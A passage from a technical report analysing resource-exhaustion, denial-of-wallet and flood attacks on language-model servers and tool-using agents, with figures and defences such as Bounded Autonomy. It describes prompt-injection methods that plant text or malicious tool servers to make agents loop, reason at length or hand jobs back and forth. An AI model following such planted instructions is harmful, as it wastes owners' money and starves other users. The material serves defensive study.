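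Adding GPUs weakened the attack on vLLM. Wang and colleagues split the model across two, four and eight GPUs while keeping the attack's strength fixed. Four GPUs had enough cache to prevent most of the repeated preemption, and eight neutralised the attack. A stronger attack might still have succeeded, but it would have cost the attacker more.

The attack also failed against Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker spent $3.73, but ordinary users' TTFT was 127 milliseconds during the attack, compared with 144 without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's maximum context of 8,192 tokens in their set-up and its tendency to finish answers early. Requests that finish early free their memory before the cache can fill.

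Wang and colleagues tested their vLLM attacks on a single server they controlled rather than a production service. The server used the default first-come-first-served queue and did not limit how much cache one customer could hold. They acknowledge that customer quotas or different queue rules would weaken the attack.

### Reconciling the negative finding with ThinkTrap

ThinkTrap, a method of finding short prompts that produce very long answers, seems to contradict the finding that long answers are harmless to other users. Li and colleagues cut a server's throughput to about 1 per cent of its original level with only a few such prompts a minute.

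Much of the difference could come from the output limit. The number of answers in progress equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. If every answer runs to the limit, it holds on average half that many tokens while it is running. The cache needed is therefore roughly

arrival rate × time per token × (output limit)² / 2

The table applies this to ten malicious prompts a minute on the Qwen3-8B server. It uses the normal rate of 34.78 milliseconds per token and leaves out the prompts themselves, legitimate traffic and the slowdown as the cache fills.

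| Output limit in tokens | Time per answer | Answers in progress | Cache needed in tokens | Share of the 170,000 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 36 seconds | 6 | 3,000 | 2% |
| 4,096 | 2.4 minutes | 24 | 49,000 | 29% |
| 8,192 | 4.7 minutes | 47 | 195,000 | 114% |
| 32,768 | 19 minutes | 190 | 3.1 million | About 18 times |

With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same ten prompts a minute would barely affect other users, but with a limit above about 7,700 they would eventually fill the cache. ThinkTrap's test on a small server with four consumer GPUs allowed 32,768 tokens, which would have filled the L40S card's cache too.

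At 4,096 tokens, the outcome depends on batch size. The cache has plenty of room for the 24 answers in progress, but a server with sixteen batch slots can finish only 6.7 of them a minute. Ten requests arrive each minute, so the queue grows by more than three a minute and ordinary users wait behind it. A server with forty slots would have sixteen slots free for other users.

Memory and batch size can't explain every slowdown. The small ThinkTrap server slowed down even with a limit of 256 tokens, probably because it generated tokens slowly.

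The published results don't show how much each factor contributed. Wang and colleagues left ThinkTrap out of their comparison of attacks. The conference slides by Li and colleagues give an output limit of 4,096 tokens but not the batch size, which determines the outcome at that limit. The slides' 1 per cent figure also doesn't separate the attacker's tokens from other users'. A server busy with long answers can still produce many tokens in total, even if legitimate users get very few.

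### How repetitive text overloads a few experts

RepetitionCurse makes each prompt token slower to process instead of making the answer longer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert layer contains several subnetworks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

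Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has 32 layers with eight experts in each, and its router picks two experts per token. This saves computation, but all eight experts have to be in memory because the next token may need any of them. Operators therefore often place different experts on different GPUs, an arrangement called expert parallelism. The GPUs have to combine their results at the end of each expert layer, so they all wait for the slowest one.

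Developers train these models to spread tokens evenly across the experts, but nothing enforces an even spread once the model is in service. Huang and colleagues found that highly repetitive text makes the spread uneven. The repeated tokens have almost identical representations, so the router sends them to almost the same experts.

Suppose a batch has 16,384 tokens and each of Mixtral's eight experts is on its own GPU. Two experts process each token, which makes 32,768 pieces of work, or 4,096 per GPU if the load is even. If every token goes to the same two experts, their GPUs have 16,384 pieces each, four times the balanced load, while the other six have none. The batch can't continue until those two GPUs finish.

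Huang and colleagues give a general formula for the worst case. If the router picks k experts per token, each GPU holds m experts and there are D GPUs, the busiest GPU can have at most

min(k, m) / (k/D)

times its balanced load. For Mixtral on eight GPUs this is 1 / (2/8) = 4.

With fewer GPUs, the imbalance depends on where the two chosen experts are. On four GPUs with two experts each, the busiest GPU has four times its balanced load if it holds both chosen experts and twice if it holds only one. On two GPUs with four experts each, the busiest GPU has twice its balanced load if it holds both, and the load stays balanced if they are on different GPUs. The attacker can send all the tokens to one pair of experts but can't choose the pair.

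If the pair of experts were random in each layer, they would share a GPU in one in seven layers on four GPUs, and in three in seven on two GPUs. The table compares the resulting average loads with measurements from a server with eight A800 GPUs running batches that contained only attack prompts. All figures are multiples of the normal value.

| GPUs | Calculated load on the busiest GPU | Measured time in the expert layers | Measured TTFT |
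|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 2.68 | 2.48 |

The calculation predicts the direction of the effect correctly but overestimates its size on eight GPUs. Ordinary text doesn't divide evenly between the experts, so some GPUs are already slower than others in normal use. Part of the time a GPU spends on a layer may also be fixed, regardless of the number of tokens. Either would bring the measured ratio below four.

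TTFT rises by a smaller factor than the time spent in the expert layers because prefill includes other work. For the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral on eight GPUs, the expert layers took 3.12 times as long and TTFT rose by a factor of 2.48. The end-to-end formula gives the same result if those layers normally account for 70 per cent of TTFT. With the same share, it predicts a factor of 1.66 when attack prompts make up half the batch, and the measured factor was 1.65. The formula fits the base model less well, since the two measurements for that model imply shares of 88 and 60 per cent.

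### Where the factor of 3.06 comes from

Gu and colleagues report that RepetitionCurse raised latency on Mixtral-8x7B by a factor of 3.06. That figure is the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval from a test on a commercial API, not a measurement of the eight-GPU arrangement. In the API test, Huang and colleagues sent 100 repetitive and 100 normal prompts, each with a length of 20,000, and asked for a single output token. The mean TTFT was 25.8 seconds for the repetitive prompts and 5.3 seconds for the normal ones, a ratio of about 4.9.

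The provider's arrangement of GPUs is unknown, so the result can't be compared directly with the theoretical maximum of four. The ratio of 4.9 is higher than routing alone could cause under any even division of Mixtral's eight experts. Queueing or other differences in how the provider handled the prompts may have added to it. The API test also didn't include a model without experts, so it can't show how much slower repetitive prompts are for other reasons. The private server's factor of 2.48 is better evidence for the mechanism.

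The same survey lists Misrouter as an attack that multiplies latency by 2 to 4. However, the stated aim of *Misrouter* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) is to steer tokens towards experts that are more likely to produce harmful content, not to increase latency.

### Idle GPUs and slow users

A request in the same batch as the attack prompts waits for the overloaded GPUs, even if its tokens go to other experts. Requests queued behind that batch also start later. When half of each batch was attack prompts, time to first token on eight GPUs rose by a factor of 1.61 for Mixtral and 1.12 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

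Two of the server's eight GPUs have no spare capacity, while the other six are idle. This local bottleneck starves the batch of computing power available elsewhere in the server. An operator looking at average GPU use might conclude that the server was lightly loaded. The imbalance ends when the batch finishes, but any backlog remains.

Adding GPUs can make this worse. With batches containing only attack prompts, going from 8 to 32 GPUs increased the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B from a factor of 1.22 to 2.15. Each GPU then held fewer experts, so more GPUs could sit idle while a few handled most of the load. More GPUs had protected the vLLM server against Fill and Squeeze, but that server split every layer across all its GPUs and gained cache memory from each one. Huang and colleagues recommend that operators limit how many GPUs they spread experts over until engines can balance the load better.

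They also estimated how many requests would still meet a deadline that 99 per cent normally meet. If every request took 2.48 times as long, 86.4 per cent would meet it with one real pattern of request lengths, and 96.2 per cent with a more varied one. They calculated these figures from an assumed distribution of waiting times rather than by counting late requests, and assumed that everyone's requests would slow down as much as those in batches made up entirely of attack prompts.

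Moving experts between GPUs offers partial protection. Some operators use software that rearranges them periodically, for example every ten minutes, based on recent traffic. Huang and colleagues calculated how strongly an attack would concentrate work on one GPU, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, the score was 0.15 when the software placed the experts using only ordinary traffic and 0.14 when it also used attack traffic. Placing the experts that receive repetitive text on separate GPUs lowered the score to 0.08.

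For Mixtral on four GPUs, the same placement achieved only 0.52, compared with 0.54 for the software that had been exposed to the attack. The placement made no difference for Llama-4-Scout, which sends each token to a single expert, because one GPU has to hold that expert wherever the operator puts it.

Repetitive prompts are difficult to filter out. A second language model can measure how predictable a prompt is, and repeated text scores as extremely predictable. But some legitimate code does too, so a filter strict enough to stop the attack might also reject that code. Running a second model on every prompt would also use GPU memory and delay the first token for all users.

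## Agents that loop, wait and accumulate context

A service can limit every model answer to 4,096 tokens and still use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one agent task. The agent calls the model repeatedly, resends the earlier text each time, and waits between calls for tools that third parties may have written. An attacker can increase the number of calls, the text in each call or the wait between them without making any single answer unusually long. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues) attributes this weakness to a lack of comprehensive controls on agents' resource use.

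### Paying for the same text again

Suppose a tool returns 20,000 tokens and the agent makes 15 more model calls before it finishes. If the result stays in the history, all 15 calls include it, which adds 300,000 input tokens. At $2 per million input tokens, this costs the agent's owner 60 cents, compared with 4 cents if only one call included the result.

The total grows faster if the tool returns a long result every time. With 15 results of 4,000 tokens each, the first result appears in 15 later calls, the second in 14, and so on. The agent processes 4,000 × 120 = 480,000 tokens, although the tool returned only 60,000.

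Prompt caching lowers the price, because many providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have already processed it. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The owner pays full price for the 20,000-token result in the first of the 15 calls and a tenth of that in each of the other 14. The 300,000 tokens then cost as much as 48,000 uncached ones, or just under 10 cents. If a slow tool delays each call until the cached text has expired, the price returns to 60 cents.

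The discount doesn't reduce the memory the text uses. On the Qwen3-8B server from the earlier examples, 20,000 tokens take up 2.9 GB of KV cache during every call that includes them. An oversized result can therefore be a denial-of-wallet attack on the owner and contribute to exhaustion on the server. A limit on answer length has no effect on either, since the extra tokens are all input.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of accumulation on customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a public test for agents that use tools. Without an attack, the agent used an average of 179,400 tokens per task. Adding 64 KB of repetitive text to one tool result raised the average to 285,500. At about four bytes per token, the added text is about 16,000 tokens, so the agent must have read it six or seven times. Adding 512 KB raised the average to 912,800, which implies between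 five and six readings.

*Persistent Billable State* (2026) argues that permission to run a tool shouldn't automatically allow the tool's output to reappear in every later prompt at the owner's expense. It recommends adding controls where the software decides what to keep, including compressing old results and limiting how much the history can grow. Its scan of existing agent software found few visible safeguards of this kind.

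### Tools that hold up a task

A tool can also deny service without adding any text. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 malicious behaviors that an attacker could build into a tool before uploading it to a public site where users find tools for their agents. Some delay the tool's response with endless loops, excessive retries or long sleeps. Others take over the processor or GPU, or encrypt the files the agent needs.

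A sleeping tool starves one task because the agent can't continue without the tool's response. Meanwhile, the model server has spare capacity and nobody pays for tokens. If the agent holds a worker that other tasks need, as in the hospital example, those tasks starve too. The model's request to run the tool may be only 40 tokens long, and the model writes nothing while the tool sleeps, so it doesn't reach a limit on answer length.

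A timeout on each tool call helps, but timeouts add up. Chen and colleagues allowed 120 seconds per call and 400 tool calls per task. An agent that timed out on every call could wait more than 13 hours under those limits alone. Their system also had a 35-minute deadline for the whole task, which 18 timeouts would exceed.

A tool that takes over the processor exhausts resources on the machine where it runs. On a laptop, this mainly affects the person who installed the tool, but on a shared server it can slow everyone's agents. If the agent calls a commercial model over the internet, the provider's GPUs are unaffected. If the model runs locally, the tool and the model may compete for the same GPU.

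Hu and colleagues used AI coding models to write 100 tools for each behavior and automatically tested whether each tool pushed the response time or processor load above a set threshold. Without this check, three open models produced working delay tools in 62 to 93 per cent of attempts, but working processor-load tools in only 2 to 38 per cent. The tests show that such tools are easy to make, but they didn't measure how long an agent's users would wait. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and also flagged harmless ones.

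The same list includes tools that steal a user's API keys and send large numbers of requests with them. Hu and colleagues classify this under confidentiality because it begins with a theft, but they note that it can use up the victim's quota or run up a bill. The victim could therefore suffer denial of wallet, starvation once the quota runs out, or both.

### False errors and repeated attempts

An agent that receives an error often retries, which is sensible if the fault is temporary. An attacker who can cause errors, or produce text that looks like them, can exploit this. *Breaking Agents* (2024) tested attacks that make an agent repeat commands until it reaches its iteration limit. It also describes such loops as one of the most common agent failures even without an attack.

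A limit helps only if it covers the whole loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) considers agents whose retry caps, timeouts or iteration limits are missing, ineffective or apply to only part of the repeated path. For example, the software that contacts a tool might try three times before reporting an error, the agent might run the failed step up to four times, and the surrounding workflow might start the agent up to five times. No single limit is higher than five, but together they allow 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 attempts.

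If an agent calls the model 20 times, and each call includes a history of 30,000 tokens and returns a 100-token request for another attempt, the model processes 600,000 input tokens. It writes only 2,000 tokens in total, and each answer is far below any reasonable output limit.

Chen and colleagues tested a mild version by intercepting up to four tool calls per task and returning false timeout errors. Average token use rose by 22 per cent, from 179,400 to 218,300, and the share of tasks completed fell from 76 to 43 per cent. The harm was mostly starvation, since the tools were working but the intercepted requests never reached them. The extra tokens are a smaller denial-of-wallet effect. Because the experiment capped errors at four per task, it can't show how many tokens an uncapped loop would use.

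Retries can also exhaust a tool that many agents share. Suppose a search service can handle 100 requests per second and normally gets 90. If it fails briefly and every agent retries three times, those 90 requests can become 360 attempts, and the service may stay overloaded after the original fault is gone.

### Long chains of calls that still succeed

False errors often prevent a task from finishing, which alerts the user. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the user still gets the right answer. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a tool server describes its tools in text that the model reads. The attacker runs or impersonates one of these servers and makes a simple request look like a procedure with many steps, each requiring a long message from the agent. The server returns the correct result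 only at the end.

The team tested six models on 464 simple requests from two public collections, ToolBench and BFCL. The table gives average output tokens per request for four of the twelve combinations.

| Model and collection | Normal | Under attack | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 |
| Seed-32B, BFCL | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |
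| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 |

The headline figure of 658 times the cost refers to output tokens. The factor is this high because Mistral Large normally needed only 87 tokens on these tasks, although this combination produced the shortest output under attack. Seed-32B wrote far more under attack but has a much lower factor.

Extra input can be a substantial cost, though Zhou and colleagues treat it as secondary. Suppose an agent makes six tool calls and writes 10,000 tokens in each. The model has to read all the earlier calls to write each new one, and all six to write the final answer, which adds 210,000 input tokens. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the 60,000 output tokens cost 60 cents and the extra input adds 42 cents without caching.

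The experiment limited each answer to 16,384 tokens. With a limit of M tokens per answer, an agent that makes n calls can produce up to n × M tokens in one task. Six calls therefore allow up to 98,304 tokens, which is more than the attack's averages of 57,000 to 90,000. Lowering the limit to 4,096 would reduce the maximum for six calls to about 24,600, but the server could then request more calls.

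The tests ran on eight H200 GPUs with 25 requests in progress at a time. Peak KV cache use rose from under 1 per cent to between 35 and 74 per cent, depending on the model. The cache never filled, but if use grows in proportion to the number of requests, 34 at a time would have filled it in the worst case. The throughput of an ordinary workload on the same machine fell by 35 to 66 per cent. By contrast, an adapted OverThink, the attack that plants a decoy problem, barely affected that workload in most of the tests.

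The attack is therefore mainly denial of wallet, but it also slows co-tenants and could exhaust shared resources at higher load. The agent's own task is delayed but not starved, since the agent eventually gets the result.

The claim that tasks still succeed holds better for some models than for others. On ToolBench, Llama-3.3-70B completed 98.1 per cent of tasks normally, and 96.2 per cent of the attacked runs had both a long chain of calls and a correct answer. For a DeepSeek version of Llama on BFCL, the figures were 95.4 and 76.3 per cent. That gap may overstate how many tasks failed, because it would include any runs in which the agent answered correctly without making the long chain of calls.

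Safety models that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacks, probably because nothing in the text was harmful. Limits on tokens or tool calls per session capped the damage, but the attack still used much of what they allowed. Zhou and colleagues think such limits throttle the attack without stopping it, though that may be enough for an owner worried about the bill. All the tests used a simulated agent with prepared tool results and one tool per task, so the numbers may not carry over to a commercial agent with many tools.

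### Correct answers that arrive too late

Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, also studied attacks that let the agent complete its task correctly, but they focused on delay. In the first stage of their attack, text planted in the agent's instructions or in something it reads leads it to open a page that the attacker controls. In the second, that page gives the agent a hard reasoning problem and more text that encourages long deliberation in later steps.

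The effect lasts because the agent's history goes into every later model call. An answer limit applies to each step separately, so the agent can still reason at length in one step after another.

With Llama-3.1-70B, a shopping task normally took 30 seconds. After the agent opened the malicious page, the task took 325 seconds and used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens, while accuracy was 96.1 per cent, compared with 95 per cent without the attack. OTora's lasting instructions made its attack more reliable than an adapted OverThink payload, taking effect in 92 per cent of cases compared with 60 per cent, but the OverThink payload produced slightly more reasoning, at 10.2 times the normal amount.

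The measurements assume that the agent has already opened the page, which was harder to achieve. Attackers with only ordinary API access succeeded at this first stage in 39 to 58 per cent of attempts, in tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are several generations old. Li, Mu and colleagues suggest estimating the overall success rate by multiplying the rates for the two stages. For a GPT-3.5-Turbo shopping agent, this gives at best 0.58 × 0.82, or about 48 per cent.

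Full access to the model's internals raised the first-stage rate to 95 per cent for the Llama shopping agent. A separate test in the same paper gives 74 per cent for the same model and type of agent, so the result may depend heavily on the settings.

The 325-second task fails if the shopping site allows five minutes for a purchase. With a ten-minute limit, the attack wastes money and annoys the customer. *OTora*'s plain-language summary calls a shopping agent that needs several minutes to add an item to a cart "effectively broken".

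The paper counts an early stop as a success for the defence because it ends the attacker's use of resources. The agent's owner might agree, since stopping early reduces the denial-of-wallet effect, but it also starves the task of resources, and the customer doesn't get the item.

### From one agent to others

Agents increasingly send one another messages, and a message can carry an attack. *Mobius Injection* describes a self-triggering message that makes agents in a network keep triggering more work. Each agent may stay within its own limits while the network's total workload grows. For example, if every agent that receives a message passes work to two others, one call becomes 63 after five rounds, even though no agent acts more than once.

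In reported experiments, Mobius Injection increased the number of calls by a factor of up to 51 on a single node. In a separate measurement across several nodes, it increased 95th-percentile latency by a factor of up to 229. The experiments covered 12 models and six agent programs, three of which were coding agents.

If 95 per cent of requests normally finish within two seconds, a factor of 229 raises that time to more than seven and a half minutes. Queues could account for much of such an increase. A server running at 1 per cent of its capacity could handle 51 times as many calls, but at 2 per cent its queue would grow for as long as the attack lasted. The attack combines exhaustion, which affects everyone who uses the same servers, with denial of wallet for whoever pays for the extra calls.

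A network of agents can also get stuck even when traffic is low. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested CrewAI, a framework in which agents delegate jobs to one another. A delegated job counts as finished only when the other agent responds. A malicious website led two agents to hand the same job back and forth, so each depended on the other's response. The run used up its allowed iterations and ended with an error.

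This is close to a deadlock, except that the agents keep making calls instead of waiting. One task is starved, and the iteration limit determines how many calls the agents make before they stop. The experiment began with the malicious content already in place, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could get it there.

Agents can also depend on a common component without exchanging any messages. If several agents share a safety filter, a delay in that filter can hold them all up.

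### A token budget for each subtask

Chen and colleagues propose a defence called Bounded Autonomy, which limits an entire task instead of a single answer. Trusted software called the host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts. An airline task might have one subtask for finding a booking and another for changing it. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't create new subtasks to get more tokens.

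The agent can't declare a subtask finished either. Before opening the next subtask, the host checks the business's records, for example to see whether the booking has changed, and then replaces the old conversation with a short list of facts. If this removes a 20,000-token tool result after three calls, the result adds 60,000 input tokens to the task instead of 300,000.

Every model call goes through a gateway, which reserves enough tokens for the whole prompt and the longest permitted answer. After the call, the gateway counts only the tokens used against the subtask's budget and returns the rest. The table shows a harmless subtask with three calls, each allowed up to 16,000 output tokens but producing only 500.

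| Call | Input tokens | Reserved before the call | Actually used | Total budget needed to start the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 21,000 | 5,500 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 23,000 | 7,500 | 28,500 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 25,000 | 9,500 | 38,000 |

The subtask uses 22,500 tokens but needs a budget of 38,000, because the gateway must be able to reserve a full-length answer even for the last call. Chen and colleagues calculate a reference requirement from harmless runs. They record the requirement of the most demanding subtask in each task, take the 95th percentile across tasks, and adjust it using held-out tasks. They then set the budget by adding 2 per cent to this figure, or to the reservation for the subtask's first call if that is larger. In the example, a reference requirement of 38,000 gives a budget of 38,760.

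Suppose a malicious tool adds 20,000 tokens of junk after the second call, when the agent has used 13,000 tokens and has 25,760 left. The third call would need 29,000 tokens for input and 16,000 for the answer, so the gateway refuses it and the model never reads the junk. This limit is an admission cap because the gateway checks it before the model does the work.

The budget is looser for easy subtasks because its reference comes from the most demanding subtask in each harmless task. A subtask that normally takes one short call gets nearly the same budget as one that takes ten, and an attacker can waste the difference without triggering the limit.

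After a refusal, the host freezes the subtask and may try to recover it. It rebuilds the context from verified facts, leaves out suspicious material, and takes the tokens for the new attempt from a separate pool. In the experiments, the pool held 10 per cent of the task's total tokens and allowed three attempts across all subtasks. The pool is never refilled, because if each failure added tokens, an attacker could keep causing failures to get more.

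At any moment, every token in the task's total allowance is in one of five places:

total cap = spent + reserved for calls in progress + left in subtask budgets + not yet allocated + left for recovery

None of these amounts can be negative, so token use can't exceed the cap as long as no call uses more than its reservation. The equation covers only tokens, and a sleeping tool uses none, so the gateway also needs the time limits described above and a limit on the number of calls.

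### What the budgets saved and what they cost

Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no budgets, checks or recovery. They used 127 test tasks and two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Without attacks, the defence made little difference. With Qwen, the agent completed 76 per cent of the tasks with or without it. With DeepSeek, the agent completed 86 per cent with the defence and 83 per cent without it, a difference of about four tasks. Average token use changed by less than 2 per cent. The effect varied more by type of task. For example, Qwen's success on retail tasks fell from 69 to 64 per cent with the defence, or about two tasks out of 39.

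The next table gives the results with Qwen at the highest level of each attack. "Added messages" means up to four blocks of junk, 128 KB each, inserted into the agent's context after tool calls.

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Tokens saved | Tasks completed without and with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None | 76% and 76% |
| One tool result with 512 KB of junk | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with defence |
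| Added messages | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

The defence worked best against the huge tool result, which the gateway could measure before it reached the model. False timeouts are short and add few tokens, so a token budget could save little.

With added messages, the defence cut token use by 22.5 per cent, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Token use per completed task (average token use divided by the share of tasks completed) rose slightly, from about 482,000 without the defence to 495,000 with it. This test may also understate how much accumulated context can increase token use. Four 128 KB blocks raised the undefended agent's use less than a single 64 KB addition to a tool result did, perhaps because the blocks stayed in the context for fewer calls or because more tasks ended early.

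DeepSeek showed a similar pattern. The defence cut token use by about 74 per cent for the largest tool result and by much less for the other attacks. However, the defended agent succeeded less often than the undefended one at the highest levels of the added-message attack and the false-timeout attack, so the small advantage seen with Qwen under false timeouts didn't hold for DeepSeek.

Much of the defence's benefit comes from recovery. Averaged over all levels of each attack, the defended Qwen agent completed 55 to 64 per cent of tasks with recovery and 21 to 31 per cent without it. A strict budget alone would have protected the owner's money by starving most of the tasks under attack. The recovery attempts used less than 40 per cent of the tokens set aside for them.

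These results assume that the attacker can control what tools return but can't alter the host, bypass the gateway or change the records that show whether a subtask is complete. They also assume that the model provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the maximum answer length, and that the software that connects to the tools enforces timeouts and size limits. These conditions might hold for a company that runs its own customer-service agent, but probably not on a laptop where someone has installed unvetted tools that have the same access to files and keys as the agent.

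The host also needs a list of subtasks in advance and a reliable way to check each one. An airline can look up whether a booking has changed, but no database records whether an agent has finished researching a medical question. For such open-ended work, an owner can still cap total tokens but cannot tell slow progress from a loop as reliably.

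## Request floods at public chatbot services

Ordinary questions can overload a chatbot if they arrive faster than the service can answer them, even if no prompt is unusually long and no answer reaches its length limit. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, the requests come from many machines at once, often a botnet, a network of remotely controlled, hijacked devices. A surge of real users can have the same effect, so outsiders often can't tell whether an overloaded chatbot is under attack or receiving unusually high legitimate traffic.

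### How delay grows as a service fills up

In the one-server queueing model mentioned earlier, the average time a request spends in the system, including its own processing, is

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

Suppose a service can finish 10 requests per second. If 8 requests arrive per second, the average response time is 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 seconds, and if 9.5 arrive, it is 2 seconds.

| Arrivals per second | Average time in the system | Average number of requests in the system |
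|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 seconds | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 4 |
| 9 | 1 second | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 seconds | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 seconds | 99 |

Above 10 arrivals per second, the queue grows without limit, which is a case of exhaustion.

If legitimate users send 8 requests per second, an attacker can quadruple the delay by adding 1.5 per second and overwhelm the service by adding slightly more than 2. At night, when legitimate users might send only 2 per second, the attacker would have to add more than 8. A flood of a given size therefore does the most harm when the service is already busy.

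The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, join a single unlimited queue and are processed one at a time in order of arrival. Processing times follow an exponential distribution, so most are shorter than average and a few are much longer. The model also assumes that nobody gives up or resends a request. Its results are long-run averages, and a burst of a few seconds would end before waiting times reached them. Botnets violate the independence assumption because their devices can all send requests on the same command. Requests that arrive in bunches wait longer.

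Language model servers also work on many requests at once. A service that can handle 100 requests at a time, each taking 10 seconds, can finish 10 requests per second too. By the standard queueing formula for this case, a new request waits about 0.01 seconds on average when 8 requests arrive per second, and about one second when 9.5 arrive. A large service can therefore seem unaffected until it is nearly full and then slow down abruptly.

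Variable answer lengths make the delays worse. The server in the earlier example handles one request at a time, with 8 arrivals per second and an average processing time of 0.1 seconds. If every request takes exactly 0.1 seconds, the average time in the system is 0.3 seconds. If 99 requests in 100 take 0.05 seconds and the other takes 5.05 seconds, the average processing time is still 0.1 seconds, but the average time in the system rises to 5.25 seconds. About 40 requests arrive while the server processes each long one. Continuous batching reduces this effect unless long answers fill all the places in the batch or the KV cache.

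### Where a flood stops

Many floods never reach the model. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to other people's servers, such as those that computers use to set their clocks, and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send much larger replies to the victim, which can fill its network connection even if the chatbot receives no prompts.

An HTTP flood consists of complete web requests, which take up the gateway's connections and processor time. The gateway rejects requests without a valid key or login before they reach a GPU. Filtering companies such as Cloudflare stop many requests before they reach the gateway. Cloudflare reported that in the first quarter of 2025 it identified and blocked more than 60 per cent of HTTP attacks as coming from known botnets, and that another 10 per cent came from botnets that imitated web browsers. These figures cover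 attacks on all kinds of websites, not just chatbots.

| Where the flood stops | What runs short | Who goes without | What happens to the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Bandwidth or connections | Anyone trying to connect | They may sit idle |
| Login or registration | Capacity of the account servers | People signing up or logging in | They keep serving people who are already logged in |
| Gateway | Connections and processor time | Anyone sending a new request | They may sit idle |
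| Model | Places in the batch, cache memory and computing time | Everyone using those GPUs | They are fully busy |

A request flood that does not reach the model exhausts a resource pool earlier in the system. Users then cannot use the GPUs, even though the GPUs have spare capacity, so adding more GPUs would not help.

To reach the GPUs, an attacker needs accounts, stolen keys or a service that answers anonymous users. The attacker can then tie up many servers even if each device sends no more questions than an ordinary user. If 10,000 devices each send one question a minute and get a 300-token answer, the service has to generate 50,000 tokens per second. The Qwen3-8B server from the earlier examples generates about 1,150 per second for forty users, so the botnet would occupy more than forty such servers.

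Network measurements can help locate a fault. When Google's Gemini failed to answer some users on 10 June 2026, ThousandEyes (2026), a network monitoring service, found no packet loss, unusual delay or trouble reaching Gemini's public-facing servers. It concluded that the problem was probably in the systems behind them. These measurements make a flood of the network connection unlikely, but a software fault, heavy demand or a flood of accepted prompts could produce the same results.

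### The ChatGPT outages of November 2023

In November 2023, outages affected ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and two smaller services. According to OpenAI's incident log, *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), engineers began investigating shortly after noon Pacific time on 8 November and applied a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages continued. Nearly eight hours after the investigation began, OpenAI attributed them to "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". It declared the incident over about 25 hours after the first notice.

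OpenAI did not say what kind of traffic it saw or whether the requests reached the GPUs. Windows Central's *ChatGPT confirms outages caused by DDoS attack* describes users who saw "too many requests" errors, high-traffic warnings and unanswered queries. The errors suggest that the service turned away at least some requests before the model processed them, but a surge of real users could produce the same errors.

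Demand surged that week after OpenAI introduced new features at a developer event. Chief executive Sam Altman said use of the features was "far exceeding" expectations. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) reports that OpenAI was staggering their release and expected more short-term instability. SC Media reports that ChatGPT had partial outages the day before, and that OpenAI's image generator had elevated errors the day before that. The demand may therefore have left OpenAI with less spare capacity when the abnormal traffic arrived.

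A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for the attack in a Telegram post and cited OpenAI's ties to Israel as a motive. SC Media reported that OpenAI had not named an attacker, and quoted Callie Guenther, a threat researcher at the security company Critical Start, as saying that without technical evidence the claim might be a publicity stunt. Windows Central wrote that the attacker was "for sure" Anonymous Sudan and suggested that Russia might be behind the group.

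Later evidence made the claim more plausible. In October 2024, Krebs on Security (2024) reported US charges against two brothers accused of running the group, and listed OpenAI among the targets the group had claimed to have attacked. A US Department of Justice indictment describes both men as Sudanese nationals and alleges that the group's tools relayed traffic through large numbers of proxy devices. According to The Record, US officials linked the group's main tool to more than 35,000 attacks and said that one attack by the group closed a Los Angeles hospital's emergency department to new patients for about eight hours. The group was probably capable of disrupting ChatGPT, but this doesn't prove that it did.

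### What DeepSeek blamed on attacks and on demand

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. Within a week, its assistant was the top free app in Apple's US store. According to *DeepSeek hit by cyberattack as users flock to Chinese AI startup*, a Reuters story published by KSL, the outages on 27 January were the company's longest in about 90 days and coincided with the app's surge in popularity.

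In its incident log, DeepSeek (2025) reported degraded performance on its API and web chat from the evening of 27 January, Chinese time. Just after midnight it announced that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", but that existing users could still log in. It applied several fixes over the following days and closed the incident on 8 February. DeepSeek did not describe the attacks or give a cause for the degraded performance in the log.

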